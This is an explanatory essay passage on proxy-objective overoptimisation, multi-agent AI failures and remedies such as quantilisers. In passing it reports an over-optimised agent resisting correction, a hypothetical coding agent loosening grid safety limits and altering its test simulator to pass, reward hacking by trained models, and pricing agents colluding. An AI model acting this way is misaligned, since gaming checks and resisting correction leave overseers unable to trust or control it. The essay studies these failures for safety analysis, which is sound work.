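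Two gaps therefore separate what the developers want from what the model does. Measuring the tail of the combined error would require the formula that nobody has, so Maier and colleagues conclude that the point at which more optimisation turns harmful can't be located in advance. They also assume that staying in operation and gaining resources help an agent with almost any goal, and infer that an over-optimised agent would end up resisting correction. They propose limiting how far developers optimise such systems.

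Their point about the breaking point is sound as far as theory goes, but not knowing how the error's tail behaves doesn't mean a bad tail is normal. They do argue that a bad tail can be expected because a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unmeasured, and the error can grow along any of them. That makes the strong case possible, but how likely it is depends on what a system gains by sacrificing the unmeasured things.

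The training errors are also weaker support than they appear. A finite sample does change the objective, as Maier and colleagues note, but a search that stops short of the best score applies less pressure, and stopping early is one of the remedies they propose. Developers can also watch for the breaking point during training by checking samples of the model's work against what they really want. That works for tasks people can judge, such as answering a legal question with a known answer, but it helps much less when nobody knows how to evaluate what a system does.

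### A proof that competence can be catastrophic

The results so far mostly concern stalled or declining value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a capable agent with an imperfect objective does much worse than an incapable one.

In their model, an outcome is a whole course of events, and the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward before the agent learns about its surroundings. The agent then learns the exact probability that each policy will produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, which is what "consequentialist" means here.

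Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The **contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the surroundings or the designer's wishes. In their example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The **primordial value** is the best expected true reward from an agent that understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues an objective chosen without knowledge of what people want. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula.

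The designer picks a safety threshold between the two baselines, at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. A catastrophe is an expected true reward below that threshold. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, because the loss need not be irreversible, and a threshold close to the contemporary value would class fairly modest losses as catastrophes. The definition also allows for worse results, such as those of an agent that maximises the exact opposite of what the designer wants.

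Random behaviour is safe in this model because most terrible outcomes are hard to reach. A clumsy agent stays near the present state of the world, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. A competent agent can reach far stranger outcomes and pursues the one with the highest proxy reward. If the proxy carries little information about the designer's wishes, that outcome is not much better than a random choice from those the agent can reach, most of which are bad.

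However, the gap between the baselines is an assumption of the model, not a result. It suits a machine that starts with no power over anything, but not a car at motorway speed, where random steering is deadly and the passengers depend on competent driving to stay alive.

### How much must a designer say?

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns how much information a safe proxy must contain. Marklund and colleagues explain it with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. A fraction *p* of outcomes are safe, and each outcome is attainable with probability 1/L, whether or not it is safe.

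One can picture this as sorting all the outcomes at random into *L* groups and then drawing one group, whose outcomes are the only attainable ones. The designer must write the proxy before the draw. The agent then learns which group was drawn and pursues the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. Identifying a single safe outcome protects the agent in only one draw out of *L*. To make the agent safe with probability *v*, the designer needs information about the groups in general, because any of them might be drawn.

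Without any information, the favourite in a group is safe with probability *p*. Raising that probability to *v* takes at least

d(v, p) = v · log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))

bits, and there are *L* groups, so the total is at least L · d(v, p). Theorem 1 extends this to rewards that vary between −1 and 1 and to policies with uncertain results:

information needed ≥ d(V, B) / A.

*V* is the safety threshold, and *B* is the baseline term, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. *A* is the attainability, the average chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. If the proxy holds less than the required amount of information, the agent's expected true reward falls below *V*. Marklund and colleagues argue that no designer could supply that much information.

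For example, with a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, d(V, B) is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than most phone photos. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million answers about what people prefer, which would take a large but feasible survey.

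| Baseline term | Attainability | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | one in a million | 6 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | one in a trillion | 6 terabytes |

The theorem gives a minimum, so a real designer might need much more. But it rules out a safe objective in practice only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer, or any particular outcome vastly less attainable, than in the first row. Rarity has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. Cutting the baseline term from one in a hundred to one in 10³⁰ multiplies the requirement by only about 21, whereas making outcomes a million times less attainable multiplies it by a million.

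Marklund and colleagues have much larger quantities in mind. They discuss a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future requests, data and test results, and suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bound depends on the share of records that are safe, not on the length of each record. If half of all possible records were safe, one bit would be enough to point to a safe one. The argument therefore needs safe records to be an almost inconceivably small share of the total. Marklund and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that most outcomes are nearly worthless to people.

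### Similar outcomes and changing objectives

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one learns nothing about the others. But when people express a wish, such as "keep the hospital's power on", it covers an enormous number of outcomes. An agent that can generalise from such an instruction needs far less information than one that must be told about each outcome separately.

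Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into categories whose outcomes all have the same true reward, and the rewards of different categories are independent. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a category but not at all between categories. The bound has the same form, but attainability now means the chance that a capable agent can reach the *category*.

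They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If policies have deterministic results and every outcome in a category is attainable whenever any of them is, the category is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. The conclusion depends heavily on the outcomes being attainable together. Suppose a category holds a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the requirement falls from 2.33 million bits to fewer than four.

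Real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes, but some broad categories look easy to reach. "The power grid runs much as it did last year" describes many outcomes, and human operators achieve one of them every year. If even one category is almost always attainable, Theorem 2 sets almost no minimum. A safe objective might still be hard to write, but the theorem would no longer show that it is.

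The designer needs separate information about every group because the argument also assumes that the objective is fixed before the agent learns what it can attain. In the toy case, a designer who could wait for the draw would need information about only one group, which is 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that a designer could give feedback while the agent works, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would be enough. Either would help little if the agent did something irreversible before anyone corrected it.

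They also point out that any failure can be patched once someone has seen it. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The operators could forbid both tricks. The worry is that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand, much as the farmer could not protect against an unlisted pest.

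By a milder theorem in the same paper, a suitably restrained agent can beat the contemporary value even with a very uninformative proxy. The danger in this model therefore comes from combining a poor objective with great competence and no further correction.

### What has happened when people optimised proxies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard early experiment, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, in 2022. They trained language models against a learned reward model, which served as a proxy for the true reward. As a language model moved away from its starting behaviour, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

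Heavy tails would explain this decline, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two openly available reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 answers from an ordinary chat model, and the scores were distributed close to a bell curve. They then searched for strings of text that would earn extreme scores. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every text, and the reward models in the 2022 experiment may have had heavier tails. But if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true reward should not have declined at all, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors and the true value are linked.

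They use an example to show how such a link could work. Only the mediocre options have noisy scores, and the rest are scored exactly. The scores are right on average and every error is light-tailed, but the highest scores still go overwhelmingly to mediocre options that were overrated by chance. Searching harder never raises the true value of the chosen option above the mediocre range.

A newer experiment shows a more direct link. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and answer length, but not for being right. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

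The true reward stayed flat despite this collapse because Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on about 40%, averaging 0.1. After training, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on about 3.7%, averaging 0.035. It had mostly stopped giving answers, and the share of replies with a properly stated yes or no fell from 90% to 10.9%.

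The cause seems to have been the limit on replies, which was 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Since the proxy rewarded length, the replies grew until they reached the limit, and the answer, which the model was instructed to put at the end, often got cut off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before, but that rests on only about 35 answers, and accuracy fell on a smaller set of questions. They ran the training only once, with one model.

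The proxy in this experiment was bounded because each of its three parts was capped, so a heavy tail can't explain the failure. The score and the true goal competed for the same 256 tokens, just as frost and flood competed for the farmer's one unit of protection. Performance on the true goal fell even while divergence from the base model was small. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007.

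This is good evidence that a model will give up whatever its reward leaves out, but weaker evidence about proxies that developers would seriously use. Sahoo and Shenk built their proxy to ignore correctness, so it was a bad measure before optimisation began. The 2022 experiment is a better test of a measure that works at first and then stops working.

Marklund and colleagues describe most examples of this kind of failure in earlier research as benign, and say that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. In one well-known case, which Kwa and colleagues cite, a program learned to score highly in a boat-racing game without finishing the course. It only lost a race, and anyone watching could see what had gone wrong. The legal model's failure would have been just as easy to notice, since nine replies in ten contained no usable answer.

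## The view that the danger lies in interaction

The legal model failed on its own, and anyone who read its replies could have found the fault. Other researchers worry about failures that arise only when several systems interact, even if each works properly alone. Inspecting a single system would not reveal these failures. If these researchers are right, giving every system a perfect objective would not be enough to prevent them.

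Any large collection of systems contains some faulty ones, and their faults add up. To say something new, this view must show harm beyond that sum:

excess harm = L(all together) − [L(first alone) + L(second alone) + …]

where L is the loss in each case. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, set a similar standard for networks of language models. They count a risk as emergent only if tests of a single model can't reveal it, if it comes from the structure and dynamics of the interaction, and if it makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. They have not yet tested their framework, but the standard is useful for judging other people's examples.

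### Two sellers and a book about flies

The best-known example was harmless. In 2011 someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper of which was $1,730,045.91, as Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Two sellers, Profnath and Bordeebook, used programs to set their prices. Once a day, Profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times Bordeebook's. Some hours later, Bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times Profnath's. Eisen suggests sensible reasons for both rules. Profnath probably owned the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook probably didn't own it and hoped that its good ratings would attract a buyer, so it had to charge enough to buy Profnath's copy and still make a profit.

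If one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, each full round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices keep rising when *ab* is greater than 1. Here *ab* was about 1.268, so prices rose by 27% a round and grew a thousandfold in about 29 rounds. They peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day Profnath cut its price to $106.23, and Bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Under the same two rules, prices would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to return to the peak.

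Accounts of the case differ on Profnath's multiplier. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) agrees with Eisen, but the retelling in Chiodo and Müller's *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (2025) gives 0.9963. The recorded prices show that Eisen's figure is correct. Ten rounds with his multipliers, starting from the first price he saw, bring Bordeebook's price to within $35 of the recorded peak. Using 0.9963 in place of his figure for Profnath leaves it about $470,000 short.

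Neither rule is dangerous alone. Against a rival who held its price at $100, Profnath would charge $99.83 every day and Bordeebook would charge $127.06. A tester who tried each program against a steady price would pass both. The danger depends on *ab*, the product of the two multipliers, and neither seller knew the other's.

The case only just meets the standard. The lack of a price ceiling did no harm until the two programs interacted. One could still blame the individual programs, since Eisen points out that neither had a "built-in sanity check" on its prices, and a ceiling in either one would have stopped the spiral. The loss was tiny, because buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54.

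The case is weaker evidence that *optimisation* is to blame. Both programs followed fixed rules, and neither searched for the most profitable price, so interaction can cause a runaway without any strong optimiser. A program that did search, and that learned from its sales, might have prevented this one by abandoning a price of two million dollars.

### Why such collisions are hard to foresee

Chiodo and Müller call harmful interactions of this kind "algorithmic collisions", and they give three reasons to expect more of them. The first is that developers often can't find out which other programs theirs will meet, because no complete list of working algorithms exists. Even when developers know, they may not have prepared their own programs for the encounter. For example, they have trained self-driving cars mostly on data from roads full of human drivers, with little practice around other self-driving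 cars. If two such cars meet head-on, and one is designed to swerve left and the other right, they will swerve into each other.

The second reason is speed. The booksellers' programs ran one round a day, which gave a person weeks to notice. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten rounds a second, the price of a $20 book would pass $2 million in under five seconds. They cite the 2010 flash crash as a real example of systems interacting too fast for their human overseers to keep up.

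They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to a server, and the firm's system kept repeating orders it had already completed. This shows how fast automated losses can grow, but it is poor evidence for the interaction view, because one firm had installed its own software wrongly and a test of that firm's system could have revealed the fault.

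Slow collisions can also escape notice. If developers train new AI models on text that other models wrote, each generation can become less varied and less coherent than the last, and no single company can see how much of its training data came from its rivals' models. Chiodo and Müller treat this as damage that has already happened. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite preliminary work suggesting the concern might be overblown.

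The third reason is the number of possible meetings. Among *n* systems there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Twenty systems make 190 pairs and ten make 45, so halving the number of systems leaves about a quarter of the pairs. Chiodo and Müller find some comfort in this, because it means that a register or licence covering only some systems could still remove many collisions. They also warn that a fiftyfold increase in uncontrolled systems would multiply the interactions by 2,500.

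That second figure, 499,500, counts all the pairs that could meet. If each of the 1,000 systems deals with ten others, there are only 5,000 working links, and the number of links grows in proportion to the number of systems. But some dangers need three or more parties, and for these the formula gives too low a count. Twenty systems make 1,140 possible groups of three, six times the number of pairs.

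### Ten electricity firms and one cheap minute

In an example from electricity supply, many parties collide and optimisation does contribute to the harm. Chiodo and Müller imagine that electricity firms remotely control their customers' car chargers and appliances, and switch them on overnight when demand is lowest. One firm can do this to everyone's benefit. But if all the firms separately calculate the best minute to do it, they are likely to choose the same one.

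Suppose ten firms each control 200 megawatts of equipment, and the grid can absorb a sudden rise of 1,000 megawatts. Up to five firms can switch everything on at 2 a.m. without trouble. If all ten do it, demand jumps by 2,000 megawatts and parts of the grid may fail. No firm would cause any loss alone, so all the damage is excess harm.

Each firm's forecast was accurate when it was made, but it left out the effect of other firms acting on the same forecast. A fixed list of anticipated conditions assumes that the firms' own actions won't change those conditions. Better optimisation makes this problem worse, because firms with crude estimates might spread their start times over an hour, while firms that all find the exact minute of lowest demand will start together.

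British grid operators already deal with a milder version of this problem when viewers switch on their kettles at the end of a popular television programme. They can use the broadcast schedule to prepare, but they have no such schedule for the decisions ten competing firms will make at 2 a.m.

The example is hypothetical. Real firms would have some protection, but only if they acted at different moments and the price rose quickly once the first firm switched on, so that the others could see the rise and wait. Learning from experience might not help, because after a bad night all ten firms could move to the next-cheapest minute and again switch on together.

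### Five ways for agents to spoil one another's plans

In the electricity case, each firm treats its rivals as part of the background. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this kind of mistake underlies a family of failures. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own results because of what other agents do, and he sorts such failures into five modes.

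**Accidental steering** happens when several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, agent *i* moves a shared quantity by α_i, and the system becomes harmful when the total passes a threshold *a*. Every α_i is smaller than *a*, but their sum is larger. The ten electricity firms fit this pattern, with α_i = 200 and *a* = 1,000. Manheim's own examples include the Amazon book and regional fishing fleets that each see only their local stock while the whole population nears collapse.

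In a **coordination failure**, agents with compatible goals waste effort getting in one another's way. Manheim describes scientists who compete for a fixed pool of money and spend time on applications instead of research. Suppose two teams share a telescope, each has 100 hours, and each gets observing time in proportion to the hours it spends applying. A team's output is its share of the telescope multiplied by its remaining hours. If both spend one hour applying, each gets half the telescope and has 99 hours left. But either team could then gain by spending slightly more time applying. In equilibrium, both spend a third of their time on applications and still get half the telescope each.

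**Adversarial optimisation** involves an opponent who understands the victim's weaknesses. If the victim picks whichever option has the highest estimated value, the opponent can deliberately exploit the optimiser's curse, which otherwise arises by accident, by steering the victim towards the options with the noisiest estimates.

Opponents can also corrupt the victim's information, which Manheim calls **input spoofing and filtering**. They might post false reviews or place large market orders that they intend to cancel. They might also filter out true information, for example by making deals privately to keep them out of public data. Manheim notes that readers of Eisen's post had already seen that a buyer could trick a pricing program into offering a discount if the program copies other quoted prices.

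The fifth mode is **goal co-option**, in which the opponent takes control of the computer the victim runs on and changes the victim's reward, data or output. This is an ordinary security breach rather than an interaction failure in the sense used here, because the altered system no longer does what its designers built it to do.

Manheim thinks the other modes are to some extent unavoidable, because every agent needs a simplified model of its surroundings and other agents are the hardest part to simplify. In his example, two players of Texas Hold'em poker can receive about 2.8 trillion combinations of cards, counting the five on the table. Even restricted betting raises the number of possible situations to around 10¹⁸, and a good player must also work out what each bet reveals and whether it is a bluff.

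No player can model all of this, but the resulting errors may be small enough not to matter. Manheim himself mentions a program that plays two-player, no-limit poker better than any human, without a complete solution to the game. In 2019 he also described the failures seen so far as "minimally disruptive", and based his warning on what would happen as agents became more sophisticated and more common.

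### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of which systems are prone to this trouble. He argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone works carefully. Interactions are **complex** when parts affect one another outside the planned sequence of work, in ways operators can't easily follow. Coupling is **tight** when there is no slack between one event and the next, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure.

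Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, notes that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but that only hospitals are tightly coupled, because some of their processes must finish within a certain time once they start. The booksellers' programs were loosely coupled, because hours passed between price changes. With the same rules, they would have been tightly coupled if they had changed prices ten times a second.

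Perrow's theory explains why optimisers might matter, although they are not part of it. A planner who removes spare minutes from a timetable tightens the coupling between its stops, so interactions that used to be harmless become important.

Perrow also distrusted the usual remedy of adding safeguards, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recounts that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings during the Three Mile Island accident, which left the operators more confused.

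Perrow argued that tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on the spot to decide for themselves, and that no organisation can have both. The main reply comes from researchers who study organisations that do complex, dangerous work with very few accidents. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these researchers argue that some organisations do have both, because they train everyone in the same priorities and procedures and then let individuals make decisions locally.

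Some of this disagreement is about time. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be unlikely during a system's working life. If a plant has one chance in 10,000 of a disaster each year, its risk over 40 years is about 0.4%. But with 1,000 such plants, the chance of at least one disaster in that period is about 98%. Whether Perrow's conclusion should worry anyone therefore depends on how many systems there are and how bad one accident would be, as well as on how the systems are built.

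The reply is also more convincing for a single organisation than for competitors. Rival firms have no common training, and each has reasons to keep its methods secret. They can still share a system safely if someone has authority over all of them, as air traffic controllers do over the aircraft of competing airlines. Amazon could have exercised that authority over the two booksellers, but the spiral continued until somebody noticed the price.

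### Shared goals, mixed goals and unwanted cooperation

Hammond and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to advanced AI agents. They leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single system, including the problem of giving an agent the right objective. They sort the remaining risks by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same thing. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of moving left. They gave the two models descriptions of road scenes. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas untrained copies failed in 2 of 40.

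This is good evidence that parts that each work well on their own can fail together, because each model had learned a convention that works among drivers who share it. It also links interaction to the danger of tuning, since fitting the models closely to their home countries made them incompatible. But the test involved no real cars, and the models were already old when Hammond and colleagues published the result. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate.

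In their scheme, **conflict** covers any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Suppose the town has ten restaurants with 20 tables each, and 100 groups want dinner. One group using such an assistant would hold ten tables, leaving 190 for the other 99 groups. If 20 groups used one, they would hold all 200 tables and the other 80 groups couldn't book.

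No assistant in this example has a faulty objective, at least from its user's point of view. This is the strongest reply to the view that the danger lies in badly chosen objectives, because an agent can do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to a result that leaves most people worse off. One could answer that the objective should have included other diners, but that would solve the problem only if someone persuaded all the users to accept it.

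Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. This counts as excess harm only if one model managing the whole resource alone does better, since otherwise the collapses may come from poor management rather than from interaction.

The last type, **collusion**, is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high. The agents may do very well while harming customers, so collusion falls outside Manheim's definition, which requires an agent to damage its own results. Hammond and colleagues think greater capability could make both conflict and collusion worse, because both come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

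Some of their evidence can be explained without interaction. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce that result. The same model did all the rewriting, so the damage is an accumulation of its individual errors. A long chain of AI systems might well spread such errors widely, but testing one model on one article would have given a reasonable indication of the problem.

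### When interaction makes systems safer

These catalogues can't show how often interaction does harm, because their compilers were looking for failures. Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of systems with many agents, which may include greater robustness. Manheim acknowledges that cooperation can arise in such systems without anyone arranging it, and says the conditions for this are poorly understood.

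Competition is the most familiar benefit of interaction. If Bordeebook had also set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, *ab* would have been about 0.997, and both prices would have fallen by a third of a percent each round until one seller reached its costs and stopped. Buyers would have had a cheap book, even though the two programs would have been just as simple and had no more information about each other. The interaction view is right that nobody could have predicted the bad outcome from Profnath's program alone, but the same is true of the good one.

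Systems can also correct one another's mistakes. Suppose three programs check the same document, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if all three make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, which would make shared mistakes more likely. Bisconti and colleagues are similarly concerned that AI supervisors may have the same biases as the agents they monitor.

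## The view that better engineering can remove the danger

Most of the failures described so far can be seen as engineering mistakes that people could correct. If three checkers have the same blind spot, an engineer might call that a purchasing mistake and replace two of them with different programs. Similarly, the van's planner had records only of ordinary days, the farmer left the pest off the list, and the legal model's training did not reward correct answers. In each case people gave the search incomplete instructions, and it found a good design for those instructions.

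On this view, planners should improve the objective and plan for more conditions rather than optimise less. Suppose a critic prefers the van's old timetable because it copes better with roadworks. The planner can add lateness to the objective and roadworks to the list of conditions, then search again. If roadworks always delay the van by 15 minutes before the first delivery, the new search might put 15 spare minutes there and none elsewhere. Every parcel then arrives on time even when there are roadworks, and the round is still 35 minutes shorter than under the old timetable. The old slack did some good, but a planner with the right objective can do better both with and without roadworks.

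The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly confident about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and still count as normal technologies. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. If they are right, people can make AI safe in much the way they made electricity safe, with fuses, standards and inspections that improve after each accident.

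For this approach to work, engineers need time to learn from accidents while the accidents are still small. Narayanan thinks they will have it. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says that many bottlenecks separate a rise in AI capability from its effects, good or bad, and that he expects those effects to emerge over decades. In *At a glance*, a list of their own essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one from May 2025 as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

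Bottlenecks slow the spread of a new technology, but they do much less to slow an accident in a system already in use. Trading firms took years to automate the stock market, but Knight Capital's software did its damage in under an hour. The case for engineering therefore depends on remedies that are in place before an accident starts.

### Making large losses count for more

One remedy is to change the objective so that it treats a huge loss as worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. Newman and colleagues introduce the idea with gambling, where the strategy with the highest average return is certain to ruin the gambler.

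Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of doubling the stake on each bet and otherwise loses it. Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average wealth, about 38 times the starting sum after 20 bets. That average comes from the roughly one gambler in 27,000 who wins every bet and ends with a million times the starting sum, while the rest go bankrupt. A gambler who stakes a fifth of their money each time averages only 2.2 times the starting sum, but never goes bankrupt and typically finishes with about 1.5 times it.

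Newman and colleagues gave the forester in Carlson and Doyle's model the same kind of caution. If a fire burns a fraction *s* of the forest, the forester's satisfaction is

u(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^α / α

and the forester seeks the highest average satisfaction for a fixed area of firebreaks. With α = 1 this is the original model, which minimises the average loss, so a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts nine times as heavily as one that burns 10%. With α = −3 it counts about 2,700 times as heavily.

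For a two-dimensional forest, the best layout keeps the quantity

p · *s*^(3/2) · (1 − *s*)^(α−1)

the same everywhere, where p is the chance of a spark at a given spot and *s* is the size of the patch around it. With α = 1 the last factor disappears, and patches keep growing as sparks get rarer. With a negative α that factor becomes enormous as *s* approaches 1, so no patch ever fills the whole forest, however rare the sparks are. Small fires still follow the old power law, but large ones become much rarer and total losses never happen. At α = −5 the power law covers only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes.

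In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 sites, this caution lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. Even the most cautious forester gave up less than 2% of the yield. A forester can therefore optimise as thoroughly as one who takes no caution and still avoid the heavy tail.

The result has limits, some of which Newman and colleagues point out themselves. Caution could reduce average performance more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's, which divides a fixed amount of protection. They also conjecture, but did not test, that the cautious forest would cope better with a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks fall. This is reasonable, because two small patches that merge make a smaller fire than two large ones. The forester's satisfaction still has a heavy tail even though the fires don't, because a cautious forester minds each loss far more.

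### Designing for the worst case on the list

A more extreme kind of caution ignores probabilities and minimises the largest loss that any listed condition can cause. In the example of frost and flood, the worst-case design is the even split, which makes the yearly loss in ordinary times 0.4, or a quarter, higher than under the tuned design. One compromise is to minimise the average *square* of the loss, which devotes about 0.68 of the protection to frost. A flood would then cause a loss of 3.1, compared with 4 under the tuned design, and the average yearly loss would rise by only 0.04.

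The same method repairs the ship's autopilot, which failed because its designer treated the strength of the ship's response as a known number. Suppose the designer now considers every strength from half to two and a half times the modelled value, and chooses the correction *k* that does best in the worst of these cases, which is *k* = 2/3. Each step then leaves two thirds of the error at either end of the range and less in between, so the ship always settles. But when the model is accurate, this autopilot is slower than the tuned one, because each step leaves a third of the error, whereas the tuned autopilot removed all of it in one step.

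The autopilot is still unsafe beyond the range. It tolerates a response up to three times the modelled strength, but at three and a half times, each step makes the error a third larger. The revised van timetable has the same weakness. If a puncture delays the van by 15 minutes after the fifth stop, the last five customers each get their parcels 15 minutes late, a total of 75 minutes. Under the old timetable the total would have been 30 minutes, because slack at later stops would have absorbed the delay. The better-informed search produced a timetable that handles roadworks better than the old one but handles a puncture, which nobody had listed, worse.

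Making the list longer leaves less protection against each hazard. Suppose a farmer divides one unit of protection evenly among *n* hazards, and a hazard with protection *r* causes a loss of 1/*r*. Each hazard gets 1/*n* of the protection, so the loss is *n* whichever one strikes. With two hazards on the list the loss is 2, and with ten it is 10. A worst-case designer who tries to list every hazard ends up with little protection against any of them, so somebody still has to judge which hazards are worth listing.

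However, the list can be shorter than this suggests, because it needs to cover effects, not causes. Spare minutes at every stop absorb a 15-minute delay whether it comes from roadworks, a puncture or a talkative customer. A planner who lists "15 minutes lost at any point on the round" has covered all three without thinking of any of them. The remaining danger comes from effects that nobody has imagined.

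### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy that does not require a list of hazards. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her design, the **quantiliser**. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, each with its usual probability. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks at random from the best fraction *q*.

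If γ(*a*) is the usual probability of action *a*, the quantiliser chooses it with probability

P(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q* if *a* is in the best fraction *q*, and 0 if it isn't.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/*q* times its ordinary level, whatever the harm is. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. If the ranking is unrelated to disasters, the risk stays at one in a million.

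Taylor also showed that quantilisers are optimal among the strategies that limit harm in this way. How much performance a quantiliser gives up depends on how scores vary. Suppose the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Fraction *q* | Average score | Most that a one-in-a-million disaster can become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | one in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | one in 100,000 |
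| 0.01 | 2.67 | one in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | one in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | certain |

Each further tenfold cut in *q* multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the score by less than the previous cut did, so stopping early is a good trade-off. It would be a worse one if a few actions, such as curing a disease, were vastly better than the rest.

The quantiliser's limit also holds where a penalty on KL divergence fails. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the adjusted model could make extreme answers a hundred billion times as likely while incurring only a tiny penalty, whereas a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely.

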